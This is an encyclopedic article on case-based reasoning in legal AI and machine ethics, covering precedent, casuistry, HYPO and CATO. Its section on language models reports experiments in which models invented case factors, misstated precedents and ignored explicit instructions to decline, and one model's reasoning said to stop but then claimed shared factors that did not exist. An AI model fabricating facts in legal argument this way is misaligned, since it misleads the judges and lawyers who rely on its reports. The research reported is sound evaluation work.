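# Case-based reasoning systems in machine ethics and legal AI

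## What it means for a machine to reason from decided cases

Case-based reasoning means handling a new problem by comparing it with earlier problems whose solutions are recorded. In artificial intelligence, the term covers a family of programs, and since the 1980s some have dealt with legal and ethical questions. Such a program stores a collection of decided cases, called a case base. It compares the facts of a new case with those of the stored cases and uses the comparison to build an argument, forecast a decision, find material for a human adviser or give its own verdict.

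A dispute over a dismissal shows how this differs from applying a theory. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used it in *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* (2001), an essay on what such programs could then do. An airline fires a copilot for refusing to fly a plane that the copilot thinks is unsafe. State law lets employers dismiss people for any reason or none, but the state's courts have made exceptions. In one earlier case, a court held that an employer may not fire someone for refusing to commit a crime. In another, a court allowed an employer to fire someone for reporting possible regulatory violations by a bank.

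Someone with a general theory could try to deduce the answer. If employment is a contract that either side may end at will, and nothing else counts, the airline wins. If the right rule is the one that prevents the most deaths, the answer depends on what happens to air safety once copilots can refuse orders. A lawyer arguing from cases needs neither premise. The copilot's lawyer cites the employee who refused to commit a crime, because in both disputes the employer's conduct put third parties at risk. The airline's lawyer replies that nobody ordered the copilot to break the law. This is called distinguishing, which means arguing that a relevant difference stops the earlier decision from governing the new case. The airline's lawyer then cites the bank decision, and the copilot's lawyer answers that an unsafe plane can kill many people.

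Sunstein later set out the general pattern in *Analogical Reasoning* (2021). A source case has characteristics x, y and z. The new case has x and y, and perhaps also q. Some principle explains why the source case came out as it did, and if the new case falls under that principle, it should come out the same way. Finding the principle is the hard part. For the copilot, Sunstein offers two candidates that fit all the precedents. One is that an employer may never fire someone over an objectively reasonable judgment that a course of action is necessary to save lives. The other is that an employer may always fire someone who refuses a reasonable, job-related order that involves no crime. These can give opposite results, and a reasoner cannot choose between them by counting resemblances. Most of the early programs handle this difficulty by having people decide in advance which resemblances matter.

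### Precedent

A precedent is a decided case cited as a reason for deciding a new one the same way. Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States treat many precedents as binding, under a doctrine called *stare decisis*, Latin for "to stand by things decided". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a common-law precedent is part of the law because the court made it, and lower courts must follow it even when they think it mistaken. It therefore has more force than it would if it were only evidence that able judges, having heard good arguments, had probably got the law right. Private people seldom treat their own past choices as binding, and they usually reconsider a decision they come to doubt.

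The doctrine of precedent applies only where two cases are the same. Since no two cases are the same in every respect, theorists speak of cases that are the same "in all relevant respects", but it is hard to decide which respects are relevant. In one famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. That ruling could be a precedent about drinks, about anything people consume, or about any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Even when the scope of a precedent is clear, a later court may distinguish it. For example, a court may have ruled that a person must return trust property that a trustee wrongly gave them. If a later recipient has relied on such a gift and used the property as security for a loan, the court may let that recipient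 keep it, and the old ruling still stands for everyone else.

The doctrine rests on the maxim that like cases should be treated alike. In *Equity and Principles* (1982), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin pairs it with a less often quoted maxim, that significantly different cases should be treated differently. Neither maxim supplies a test of likeness. In *HYPO'S Legacy*, a history of the most influential program in the field, Bench-Capon recalls a line of decisions in which judges held a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn to be relevantly similar to an automobile. The judges grouped them because all were dangerous but not visibly so, though no everyday measure of resemblance would put them together.

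That phrase is an intensional definition of the group because it states a general condition for belonging. The bare list, from scaffold to coffee urn, is an extensional definition, which fixes what a term or principle means by listing the cases to which people have applied it. A case base defines terms extensionally. People can make such a list before anyone has found the right phrase, and judges sometimes give examples of a category without a general description of it. However, we can't tell from the list alone whether a lawnmower belongs on it.

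### Casuistry, and agreement without a shared theory

Casuistry, an old counterpart in ethics to precedent, is moral reasoning that compares a problem with paradigm cases, whose answers are agreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) gives the example of deciding whether a surrogate-motherhood contract is more like hiring a babysitter, which is clearly acceptable, or paying a prostitute, which is not clearly so. Catholic and Talmudic scholars built elaborate systems of such comparisons. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived the method in a 1988 book, *The Abuse of Casuistry*, and Jonsen adapted it for hospitals in *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*. In his version, the reasoner places the new case in a series of similar ones and is guided by how it resembles the paradigm and differs from it.

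Toulmin had seen something like this in the mid-1970s, when he worked with a national commission that the United States Congress had set up to make recommendations about research on human subjects. Five of its eleven members were scientists, and the rest were lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists. Toulmin reports that they came close to agreement on almost everything, even details, though onlookers had expected many conflicting opinions. They did so as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. They disagreed when they explained their reasons. Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and humanists to humanist ones, and "they could not agree why they agreed". Toulmin concluded that the commissioners were surer of their shared judgments than of the principles that supposedly supported them.

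This is one participant's account of one commission, and Congress had instructed its members to make recommendations. Other committees have identified the principles in conflict but failed to agree on the case. The philosopher Martin Benjamin, in *The Value of Consensus* (1995), retells the story of a hospital ethics committee that had to decide whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses may refuse a life-saving blood transfusion, as other adult Witnesses may. After two years, the committee gave up on a policy and only described the competing principles.

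Sunstein named and defended the pattern that Toulmin observed. An incompletely theorized agreement, as the term is used here, is an agreement on a particular outcome among people who disagree about the theory behind it. Sunstein's *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) gives the example of protecting endangered species, which people support because they feel obligations to nature, want stable ecosystems, or hope for new medicines. They can share the conclusion, and often a modest reason for it, without settling which of these is the real ground. People can also agree on a principle but disagree about how it applies, as when nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong but they disagree about abortion. Sunstein argues that agreements on outcomes suit judges, who sit in groups, have little time and must go on working together. Losing parties also lose less, because the court rejects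 their claim without ruling on their deepest convictions.

Sunstein's best example is the United States Sentencing Commission. Its seven members could not agree on how to rank crimes by what offenders deserve, and they lacked the evidence to set sentences by deterrence. So they took typical past sentences as the baseline and gave low-level reasons for particular departures. Sunstein grants that the commission may have absorbed ignorance or prejudice from the earlier sentences, a worry that applies to every case base.

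Toulmin and Sunstein both hope that norms could be based on cases. If people with different theories accept the same verdicts, a collection of those verdicts might guide new decisions without anyone first settling which theory is right. Benjamin notes, however, that agreement does not by itself make a position right, and that some apparent agreements are compromises. For example, the British committee on embryo research chaired by Mary Warnock recommended a limit of 14 days from fertilization. Members could endorse that limit for the sake of a single recommendation while holding more permissive or more restrictive views themselves. A program that stored "14 days" as an agreed case would leave out these differences.

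Toulmin himself raises the other caution. For about three hundred years the pontiffs of early Rome judged disputes without citing rules or even giving reasons. They could do so because Rome was small and its people shared a tradition and trusted the judges. Rules multiplied as the number of cases grew, junior judges and law schools appeared, and Rome gained an empire. Modern societies resemble the empire more than the early city, so a case base built for them will probably contain fewer verdicts that everyone accepts.

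### Why researchers in AI turned to cases

Written rules alone are often not enough for a legal program, because many legal terms are open-textured, meaning that their wording does not settle in advance which new situations they cover. American trade secret law, for instance, protects information only if its owner made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A programmer can easily encode that condition, but the program still cannot determine whether a locked door and a verbal warning were reasonable efforts. To answer such questions, lawyers look to past decisions. The survey *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2006) describes CABARET, a program that moved between rules and cases in this way to analyze tax deductions for home offices. When the facts met all but one of a rule's conditions, CABARET could use past cases to build an argument that the facts also met the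 remaining condition, or that the condition was not necessary.

Bench-Capon gives two reasons why the builders of HYPO, the first legal program to reason from actual precedents, did not have it look for statistical patterns in past decisions. They wanted to model how lawyers reason, and lawyers do not reason from statistical patterns. They also had too few cases. A statistical method would have needed hundreds or thousands, while HYPO had 33, and someone had to analyse each case by hand before the program could use it.

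The remaining reason is that lawyers must give judges and opponents grounds for their answers, and in a contested case there are usually grounds on both sides. As Rissland and colleagues point out, *stare decisis* requires similar cases to be treated similarly but doesn't say how to measure similarity, and what counts as similar can depend on the outcome one wants. Most software would have trouble with a problem defined this loosely, but a program that builds arguments can argue about which cases are similar.

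### Four different tasks

Readers, and sometimes researchers, run together four things that a program might do with a case base.

Arguing both sides means building the best case for each party from the same precedents. A program that does this does not pick a winner, so we can judge the quality of its arguments but not whether it chose the winning side. Predicting an outcome means forecasting which side a court will favour, and we can check the forecast against the court's decision. Retrieving relevant material means giving a person the past cases and principles that bear on a problem and letting them do the evaluation. Issuing a verdict means stating what ought to be done. A program that predicts outcomes accurately may still give poor verdicts, because courts make mistakes and accurate predictions will repeat them.

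Sunstein's criticism of HYPO partly concerns these differences. He accepted that HYPO could assemble relevant cases and sketch arguments and counterarguments, and thought it a large improvement on the legal search services of the time. But he denied that it reasoned by analogy, because it could not judge which principle was better. In the passage Sunstein quotes, however, Kevin Ashley, who built HYPO with Edwina Rissland, says that lawyers cite precedents because they cannot prove the right answer by deduction, and that a theory of such argument should therefore describe which arguments are more persuasive than others. Ashley had not claimed that HYPO could decide which side should win, and the program was never meant to do so. Sunstein's "not yet" was also a judgment on the software of 2001, and he expressly left open what future software might do.

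The table lists the main systems in order, with the chief task of each. The work began in 1984, when a conference paper by Rissland and colleagues introduced dimensions, which are legally relevant aspects of a case that can favour one side to varying degrees.

| Date | System | Subject | Chief task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1990 | HYPO | Trade secret law | Arguing both sides |
| 1995 | Truth-Teller | Dilemmas about honesty | Comparing two cases, a part of arguing |
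| 1997 | CATO | Trade secret law | Arguing, in order to teach students |
| 2003 | Issue-Based Prediction | Trade secret law | Predicting outcomes |
| 2003 | SIROCCO | Engineering ethics | Retrieving cases and principles |
| 2006 | Guarini's neural network | Killing and letting die | Issuing verdicts |
| 2014 | GenEth | Ethical dilemmas in several domains | Deriving principles that then yield verdicts |
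| 2021 | Delphi | Everyday moral questions | Issuing verdicts |
| 2023 onward | Language models with stored cases | Content rules and AI behaviour | Guiding a model's verdicts |

The tasks overlap in practice. HYPO has to retrieve cases before it can argue from them, and Issue-Based Prediction explains its forecasts. CATO largely replaced dimensions with factors, which are typical fact patterns that are either present or absent and always favour the same side. GenEth starts from prima facie duties, which bind unless a weightier duty overrides them. The latest entry, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026), returns explicitly to legal theory. It compares a court's precedents with a language model's training data, since both constrain what comes next, and uses Sunstein's account of analogy to examine attempts to steer models with cases.

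### What to ask of each system

Who describes the cases matters as much as who decided them. A judicial opinion may run to dozens of pages, but most of these programs receive a short coded list, and whoever writes that list decides which similarities the program can find. A judge has legal authority and a professional board has standing within its profession, while a panel of ethicists or a crowd of paid annotators has neither in the same sense.

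A program can carry over the bare verdict, a reason, a general principle or a statistical association from an old case to a new one, and any of these can mislead. The philosopher James Rachels imagined a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance and another who watches the boy drown and does nothing. Rachels saw no moral difference between them and concluded that the distinction between killing and letting die carries no weight in general. The encyclopedia's article on moral reasoning credits Shelly Kagan with the objection that a consideration may count for nothing in one pair of cases and for a good deal in another, depending on what else is present. If Kagan is right, a program that gives each consideration a fixed weight can misjudge cases.

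Builders can test a system's forecasts against court decisions, but those decisions don't show whether its arguments are good. Karl Branting faced this problem with GREBE, a program that combined legal rules with precedents. Rissland and colleagues report that he had a legal expert grade analyses by the program and by law students without knowing which were which, and that the program's work compared favourably with the students'.

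## HYPO: arguing both sides of a trade secret dispute

HYPO took the facts of a trade secret dispute and printed an outline of each side's argument, citing real cases. The name comes from hypotheticals, the invented cases that judges and law teachers use to test arguments. Edwina Rissland, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, had been studying how people reason with them. Kevin Ashley, who had a Harvard law degree and had practised on Wall Street, built the program as Rissland's doctoral student. Ashley's dissertation, *Modelling Legal Argument* (1988), rests on the view that the law has "no right answers", only arguments between competing interpretations of cases and facts.

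To see how lawyers argue, Rissland and Ashley read transcripts of oral argument before the United States Supreme Court, studied exchanges in Harvard law classes and interviewed experts on software secrets. Their paper *Hypotheticals as Heuristic Device* describes a 1986 version of HYPO with about a dozen cases, and the finished program had 33.

American trade secret law protects a business against people who take its confidential information. The plaintiff has to show that the information was a trade secret, meaning that it had value and the plaintiff made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The plaintiff also has to show misappropriation, meaning that the defendant either used the information knowing it was confidential or got it by dubious means such as deception or bribery. Defendants usually reply that the information was available from legitimate sources or that they developed it themselves.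 These conditions are open-textured, and none has a threshold, such as a number of disclosures at which the secret is lost.

### Dimensions

Everyday resemblance is a poor guide to relevant precedents in trade secret law, as it was with the scaffold and the coffee urn. A program that matched cases by product or industry would miss one of the precedents that HYPO finds for a dispute about rivets, because that precedent concerns a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors.

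HYPO compares cases by their dimensions, each of which has a range that runs from entirely favouring the plaintiff to entirely favouring the defendant. Rissland and Ashley took the dimensions from law journal articles on trade secret decisions. They counted a fact as relevant to a claim if a court that decided such a claim expressly noted the fact's presence or absence in its opinion.

HYPO's dimension for voluntary disclosure, for example, has prerequisites, which are facts that must hold before it applies. The parties must be companies with competing products, the defendant must have gained access to the plaintiff's confidential information, and the plaintiff must have disclosed some of that information to outsiders. The dimension also specifies which fact moves a case along its range, here the number of outsiders, and which direction helps the plaintiff, here downward. It also points to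 the stored cases in which it played a part. The plaintiff in *Midland-Ross* lost after disclosing its secret to 100 people, while the plaintiff in *Data General* won after disclosing its secret to 6,000, so a dimension indicates which side a fact favors but doesn't determine who wins.

The number of disclosures can take any value from zero up. Security measures have eight grades, from minimal measures to nondisclosure agreements with employees. Some dimensions have no real range. It is a strong point for the plaintiff if the defendant paid one of the plaintiff's employees to change sides, but the absence of a bribe does not help the defendant, because the dimension then does not apply. The table lists all thirteen dimensions, following Bench-Capon's description.

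| Dimension | Values it can take |
|---|---|
| Competitive advantage gained by the defendant | Continuous, from time and money saved |
| Secrets voluntarily disclosed | Continuous, the number of people told |
| Security measures adopted | Eight grades |
| Disclosures subject to restriction | A percentage in principle, but only 0 or 100 in practice |
| Vertical knowledge (about customers and suppliers, as opposed to technical knowledge) | Two |
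| Agreement supported by consideration (something given in return) | Two |
| Express noncompetition agreement with former employees | Two |
| Nondisclosure agreement between plaintiff and defendant | Two |
| Nondisclosure agreement specific about what it covers | Two |
| Disclosure in negotiations with the defendant | Two |
| Employee who changed sides was the sole developer | Two, or perhaps one |
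| Employee paid to change employers | One |
| Employee brought product tools along | One |

Only three of HYPO's thirteen dimensions have intermediate values. For the other ten, the program records little more than whether something happened, which helps explain why Ashley's next system, CATO, did not need ranges.

When several dimensions apply, each case becomes a point in a space. Bench-Capon illustrates this with an example from American search law that needs only two dimensions. Police normally need a warrant to search, but they may search a car without one if they have probable cause and the matter is urgent enough. One dimension is urgency, which runs from an object that nobody can move to a car travelling on a highway. The other is privacy, which runs from something in plain view in a public place to an intimate body search. Each precedent has a position on both, and a line somewhere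 in the space divides the searches that need a warrant from those that do not. A Massachusetts court used a similar diagram in a trade secret case involving a dog food company.

HYPO generates arguments about which side of the line the new case is on, without trying to draw the line itself. Suppose a court has upheld a warrantless search. If the new search was more urgent and intruded less on privacy, the police have an a fortiori case, meaning one at least as strong for them as the precedent was. If the new search was more urgent but also more intrusive, each side can use the precedent, so the precedent alone can't settle the matter.

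### From the facts to the claim lattice

A user enters the facts of a new dispute in a structured form, with slots for details such as the parties, their products and the claim. HYPO then checks the prerequisites of each of its dimensions. A dimension applies if all its prerequisites hold and is a near miss if only some do. In Rissland and Ashley's invented example, *Widget-King v. Cupcake*, Cupcake gains access to its rival's confidential information and saves money on developing a competing product. The dimension for competitive advantage applies, but voluntary disclosure is a near miss because Widget-King has not shared the information with outsiders.

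The program next collects every stored case that shares at least one dimension with the new one. It arranges them in a diagram that Ashley and Rissland call a claim lattice in *Compare and Contrast*. The new case is at the root, and the precedents closest to it are the most on point, meaning the most relevantly similar.

HYPO treats one precedent as more on point than another only if it shares with the new case every dimension that the other shares, and at least one more. A precedent that shares security measures and competitive advantage with the new case is therefore more on point than one that shares only security measures. But it is not more on point than one that shares only a noncompetition agreement, even though it shares more dimensions. These last two precedents lie on separate branches of the lattice, and each offers a different way of arguing the dispute.

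HYPO's subset rule needs no weights and doesn't assume that every dimension matters equally. Counting shared dimensions would be simpler but would make that assumption. The disadvantage of the subset rule is that many precedents are neither better nor worse than one another, so both sides often have a good case to cite.

To open the argument for one side, HYPO looks for the most on-point precedents that side won. It skips any precedent that the other side can counter with a more on-point case. If several precedents qualify, HYPO can build a separate argument on each.

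### USM v. Marson Fastener

*USM v. Marson Fastener*, a 1979 Massachusetts case about the manufacture of blind rivets, depended largely on whether the plaintiff's security measures were adequate. HYPO generates arguments about the case in three turns, or plies, in which one side cites a case, the other responds, and the first rebuts. The pattern is similar to oral argument before the Supreme Court, but without interruptions from the justices.

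Three precedents are closest to *USM* in the lattice, and the plaintiff won only one of them, *Space Aero v. Darling*. HYPO therefore opens its argument for USM by citing *Space Aero*. It points to the three dimensions the two cases share and argues that USM should also win.

HYPO begins Marson's response by distinguishing *Space Aero*. It needs a difference that made the plaintiff's position stronger in that case or makes USM's weaker in this one. It finds that USM had told outsiders about its process, while the plaintiff in *Space Aero* had not. HYPO can also distinguish the cases on a dimension that applies to both. For example, if the defendant in *Space Aero* had gained a bigger competitive advantage than Marson did, the older claim would have been stronger on that point.

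Marson can then cite counterexamples such as *Automated Systems* and *Crown Industries*, which are precedents that the defendant won and that are at least as on point as *Space Aero*. *Automated Systems* shares only two dimensions with *USM*, while *Space Aero* shares three. HYPO still does not treat *Space Aero* as the closer case, because those two dimensions are not a subset of the three.

In the rebuttal, USM can distinguish the counterexamples as Marson distinguished *Space Aero*. It can also emphasise any dimension on which it is stronger than a plaintiff who won, or show that a weakness is not fatal by citing a plaintiff who was at least as weak on that dimension and still won. *Data General* is an obvious case to cite for a plaintiff who has told outsiders. If 6,000 disclosures did not defeat that claim, disclosure alone cannot decide the matter, and something else must explain the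 cases that plaintiffs lost.

### Hypotheticals

Judges use hypotheticals to find out how far a lawyer's position extends. Rissland and Ashley quote the argument in *Sony v. Universal City Studios*, a Supreme Court case about video recorders. The lawyer for the studios, which lost the case, argued that Sony was liable if it sold recorders knowing that buyers would copy protected programmes. A justice asked whether it would matter if the owners of 10 percent of all programmes did not mind the copying, then asked about 50 percent. The lawyer replied that even one protected programme would be enough. The justice then asked about Xerox, which knows that some people use its machines to make illegal copies. To be consistent, the lawyer had to agree that Xerox would be liable too, and the justice observed that this was "a rather extreme position".

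HYPO generates such cases by changing the facts that it has. The 1986 account gives five ways of doing so:

- Supply the missing facts of a near-miss dimension, so that it applies.
- Make the case stronger or weaker along a dimension that already applies.
- Do either of these with a related dimension.
- Push a dimension to its extreme.
- Take a precedent that one side won and move the new case toward it.

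To turn *Widget-King* into a case about disclosure, for instance, the program might invent five disclosures to outsiders.

In *Crown Industries*, one of Marson's counterexamples, Crown accused another company, Kawneer, of copying the power pack it had developed for automatic doors. Crown had sold packs to five shops and had told a third party about the design. Ashley and Rissland gave these facts to HYPO as if they were a new dispute, and only the disclosure dimension applied. HYPO first argued for Kawneer, citing *Midland-Ross* and a similar case, *Yokana*, which defendants had won after the plaintiffs disclosed their secrets. It then argued for Crown that the plaintiff in *Midland-Ross* had told 100 outsiders and Crown only a handful (five in the paper's text, seven in the printed argument), and that the plaintiff in *Data General* had won after telling 6,000. Its rebuttal for Kawneer was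 that the 6,000 had agreed to keep the secret, while nobody had made such a promise to Crown.

That rebuttal leads to a hypothetical in which the people Crown told had also agreed to keep quiet. *Data General* would then share two dimensions with Crown's case, disclosure and restrictions on disclosure. *Midland-Ross* and *Yokana* would share only the first, so *Data General* would become more on point than either. HYPO rebuilds the lattice, replays the argument and produces a much better reply for Crown. Crown's lawyer also learns which fact to look for before the trial.

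Hypotheticals were also meant to show where the line between winning and losing falls. If a new case lies between a precedent for each side, one can vary it step by step from one precedent toward the other and ask at each step who ought to win. Bench-Capon judges that the finished system used this idea less than one might have hoped. The program described in the dissertation could suggest variants and show how each would change the argument, but it could not determine who ought to win an invented case. A person had to supply that intuition, and HYPO could not learn from the answer.

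### What HYPO leaves to people

HYPO stops after the rebuttal. Its output on *USM* shows that *Space Aero* supports the plaintiff, that *Automated Systems* and *Crown Industries* support the defendant, and how each side might distinguish the other's cases. The program does not weigh these arguments against each other or decide the case, and it has no measure of how much security makes up for a given amount of disclosure.

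HYPO can compare the two sides' arguments in one rough way. It treats a side's argument as strong when only that side has any of the most on-point precedents. In the original *Crown* facts only Kawneer had any, and in the hypothetical Crown had the best one. Researchers later scored a version of HYPO as a predictor when they tested Issue-Based Prediction. Critics also objected that the program ignores the purposes of trade secret law, so it cannot argue that one outcome would serve them better.

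Ashley evaluated HYPO's arguments against court opinions in four cases, including *USM* and *Crown*, and concluded that the program compared favourably with judges and attorneys. In *Crown*, the court relied on *Midland-Ross*, the case that HYPO had picked for the defendant. The court reasoned that selling the power packs was a public disclosure, even if a buyer would have needed an engineer to discover the secret. HYPO's choice of the same case is some evidence that it finds the cases that matter. But four cases are few, and the comparison was not independent, because *Crown* was itself in the case base and the dimensions came from a literature about court opinions of this kind. HYPO also had only 33 cases to choose from, far fewer than the thousands available to a lawyer in a library.

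### Language models and the three-ply argument

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write fluent legal argument without dimensions or a lattice. Ashley (2026), in *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation*, calls the older programs built on hand-coded legal knowledge "passé", but argues that their argument schemes can still guide a language model through its prompt. Ashley's group at the University of Pittsburgh has run several experiments of this kind, using CATO's 26 factors instead of dimensions. Many of these factors correspond to a point or a range on one of HYPO's dimensions.

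*Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on writing three-ply arguments. The models received sets of artificial cases, each set containing a new case and two precedents, with about twelve factors listed for each case. In 30 sets, the new case shared factors with both precedents, so each side had an argument to make. In another 30, it shared none with either precedent, and the prompt instructed the models to state that there was no common factor and stop. Another model, GPT-4.1, listed the factors mentioned in each argument, and the researchers compared its lists with the originals.

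| Model | Invented factors per 100 supplied | Supplied factors used | Correctly declined to argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | under 1 | 85% | 87% |
| Llama-3-70B | 4 | 78% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 9 | 73% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 4 | 69% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 65% | 0% |
| Qwen-QwQ-32B | 8 | 61% | 57% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 3 | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 42% | 0% |

The first two columns of figures come from the 30 sets in which an argument was possible. Each set contained about 36 factors, so even a seemingly low rate of invention meant that the worst model made up roughly three per argument. Even GPT-4o sometimes moved a factor from one case to another. A judge who relied on such an argument would be comparing the new dispute with a precedent whose facts were misstated.

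The results in the last column are more worrying, because three models never declined even though the instruction to do so was explicit. The DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if it found no common factors, but then claimed that the new case and a precedent shared two. HYPO leaves any precedent that shares no dimension with the new case out of its lattice, so it cannot make this mistake.

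The task was also easier than HYPO's, because the models were given two precedents instead of having to find them among 33, and they were not asked which was more on point. In the prompt's sample argument, the plaintiff's precedent shares two factors with the new case, a nondisclosure agreement and security measures. The defendant's precedent shares both of these and a third, that the defendant knew the information was confidential. Under HYPO's subset rule, the defendant's precedent is more on point, so HYPO would not have let the plaintiff open with the other one, a problem that is not addressed in the sample argument.

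In a companion experiment, *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion* (Zhang and Ashley, 2025) used one copy of a model to write each ply, a second to check it against the listed factors and a third to polish the text. The checker could send a draft back or end the argument. On cases with nothing in common, GPT-4o-mini alone wrote for the defendant's side that the new case and its precedent shared two disclosure factors, neither of which was in the new case. With the checker, the model stopped and reported that there was no common factor. Across 90 such sets, the three-copy setup raised correct refusals from 6 to 88 percent for Llama-4-Maverick, but only from 0 to 13 percent for GPT-4o.

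That zero is odd because GPT-4o had declined 87 percent of the time in the other experiment. The cases here were shorter, with four to six factors each, and the instructions differed. Either difference could be the reason, but the papers do not establish which. A model that declines reliably under one set of conditions may not under another, so a single refusal rate is weak evidence of how it will behave in practice.

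Models do better at the simplest part of HYPO's second ply. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, by Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), tested six models, including GPT-5, on pairs of cases with four factors in each case. The models first had to list every usable distinction between a new case and a precedent, and all six were right every time. They then had to pick out the distinctions that an opponent could not explain away, using CATO's hierarchy of legal concepts. The five models trained to reason at length got between 11 and 34 percent of these completely right, and the sixth got none. A simple program that applied fixed rules supplied the correct answers.

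The models in these three experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the much stronger ones released since would probably make fewer of these errors. But the comparison with HYPO does not depend on the exact error rates, because HYPO's rules exclude an unrelated precedent, while a language model has to follow an instruction to leave it out.

Language models may still help turn written opinions into dimensions or factors, a task HYPO left to people. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for the 26 factors inside three small open models. They fed the models several thousand short invented passages, most of them written to express a particular factor, and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity. For every factor, the classifier separated the passages that contained it from those that did not, almost without error. But a classifier given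 only the words and word pairs in the passages also did this almost perfectly. The result therefore can't show whether a model represents the fact that a secret was open to reverse engineering, or only the words people use when they write about it.

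## CATO: teaching law students to distinguish cases

CATO (Case Argument Tutorial) is a program that Vincent Aleven and Kevin Ashley built at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1990s to teach law students how to argue from precedents. Ashley had moved there in 1989 to a post connected with both the law school and a research centre on learning, so he had classes in which to try out a tutor. CATO covers trade secret law, as HYPO does, but has 148 cases instead of HYPO's 33.

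CATO concentrates on distinguishing cases, which beginners find harder than it looks. Desai and Ashley (2002), in *Teaching with Dialectic Arguments vs. Didactic Explanations*, describe students' usual mistake as finding differences between two cases without noticing that only some of them help their side. A student representing the defendant may point out a difference that makes the plaintiff's claim even stronger than it was in the precedent, giving the plaintiff an a fortiori argument.

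### Factors in place of dimensions

CATO describes a case by listing the factors present and the winner, whereas HYPO placed a case along its dimensions. Of CATO's 26 factors, numbered F1 to F27 with no F9, 13 favor each side. In the table, "reverse engineering" means working out a secret by examining the finished product.

| Favours the plaintiff | Favours the defendant |
|---|---|
| F2 Defendant paid an employee to change sides | F1 Plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations with the defendant |
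| F4 Defendant agreed not to disclose | F3 Employee who left was the sole developer |
| F6 Plaintiff took security measures | F5 Nondisclosure agreement was not specific |
| F7 Former employee brought development information along | F10 Plaintiff told outsiders |
| F8 Access saved the defendant time or expense | F11 Information was about customers and suppliers |
| F12 Outsiders had to keep the secret | F16 Reverse engineering could reveal the information |
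| F13 Noncompetition agreement | F17 Defendant did independent research |
| F14 Defendant used restricted materials | F19 Plaintiff took no security measures |
| F15 Plaintiff was the only maker of the product | F20 Competitors knew the information |
| F18 Products were identical | F23 Plaintiff waived confidentiality |
| F21 Defendant knew the information was confidential | F24 Public sources contained the information |
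| F22 Defendant used invasive techniques | F25 Defendant did reverse-engineer the product |
| F26 Defendant used deception | F27 Plaintiff disclosed the information in a public forum |

Bench-Capon traces 14 of the factors to points or ranges on HYPO's dimensions. The other 12 are new, and most of them concern how the defendant got the information or could have got it.

Factors make cases easy to compare, but the analyst who codes a case decides where a fact begins to favour one side, so the two sides cannot argue about it. HYPO had eight grades of security measures, and the two sides could dispute whether a given grade was good enough. In CATO, a complete lack of measures is a factor for the defendant and anything more is a factor for the plaintiff. Disclosure to outsiders (F10) also counts the same whether the plaintiff told five people or 6,000, so CATO cannot repeat HYPO's argument that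 Crown had told only a handful. Bench-Capon regards this limitation as harmless for teaching students to compare cases, since that exercise begins after someone has assigned the factors.

The students did not always accept the factors assigned to a case. *Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain* (Aleven and Ashley, 1995) describes an early trial in which some of them worked on a dispute called *Motorola*, whose factors included a bribe. The written summary said that employees who changed companies had "received substantial salaries and bonuses". Students arguing for the defendant replied that this was no bribe, because companies in a competitive market pay well to attract skilled workers. CATO could not have produced this good reply, because the program reasons only with the factors and cannot interpret the facts behind them.

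### Which differences are distinctions

One problem that students met in CATO concerns Tony Mason, who invented a cocktail called Lynchburg Lemonade that only his tavern served. Mason took some care to protect the recipe but disclosed it in negotiations with a sales agent for the Jack Daniel's distillery, who knew the formula was secret. The distillery then began marketing the same kind of cocktail and paid Mason nothing. Anyone who analysed the drink could have worked out the recipe.

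Suppose Mason's lawyer cites *Boeing v. Sierracin*, which the plaintiff, Boeing, won. The table sorts the factors that Desai and Ashley give for the two cases.

| | Favours the plaintiff | Favours the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| In both cases | Security measures; defendant knew the information was confidential | Disclosure in negotiations |
| Only in the *Lemonade* case | Only maker of the product; identical products | **Reverse engineering possible** |
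| Only in *Boeing* | **Agreement not to disclose; restrictions on outsiders; restricted materials used** | Disclosure to outsiders |

The top row lists the similarities that make *Boeing* worth citing. The distillery's lawyer can distinguish *Boeing* with the four factors in bold. Three helped Boeing and are missing from Mason's case, and the fourth hurts only Mason. The other three differences don't help the distillery because they make Mason's position stronger than Boeing's. The remaining 16 factors appear in neither case.

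To distinguish a precedent that a defendant had won, Mason's lawyer would use the other two cells in the lower rows. A student therefore has to keep track of which case contains each factor, which side the factor favours and who won the precedent.

CATO uses bad examples as well as good ones to teach students how to distinguish cases. If a student tries to distinguish *Boeing* because the distillery's product was identical to Mason's, the program prompts the student to consider whether that difference would help the defendant. It then prints the plaintiff's likely answer, that Boeing won without this advantage, so Mason should win even more easily.

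### The factor hierarchy

A distinction can favour the right side and still be easy to explain away. To show when this happens, Aleven and Ashley added abstract factors, which are more general conclusions such as "the plaintiff made efforts to maintain secrecy". The ordinary factors are reasons for or against these conclusions. The abstract factors in turn bear on five legal issues:

- whether the information was a trade secret
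- whether the defendant obtained it by improper means
- whether the defendant used it
- whether the parties had a confidential relationship
- whether the defendant had ownership rights in it

The resulting diagram is called the factor hierarchy. Its links connect reasons to the conclusions they support, rather than subtypes to broader categories. For example, a security measure is a reason to conclude that the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret, which is a reason to conclude that the information was a trade secret.

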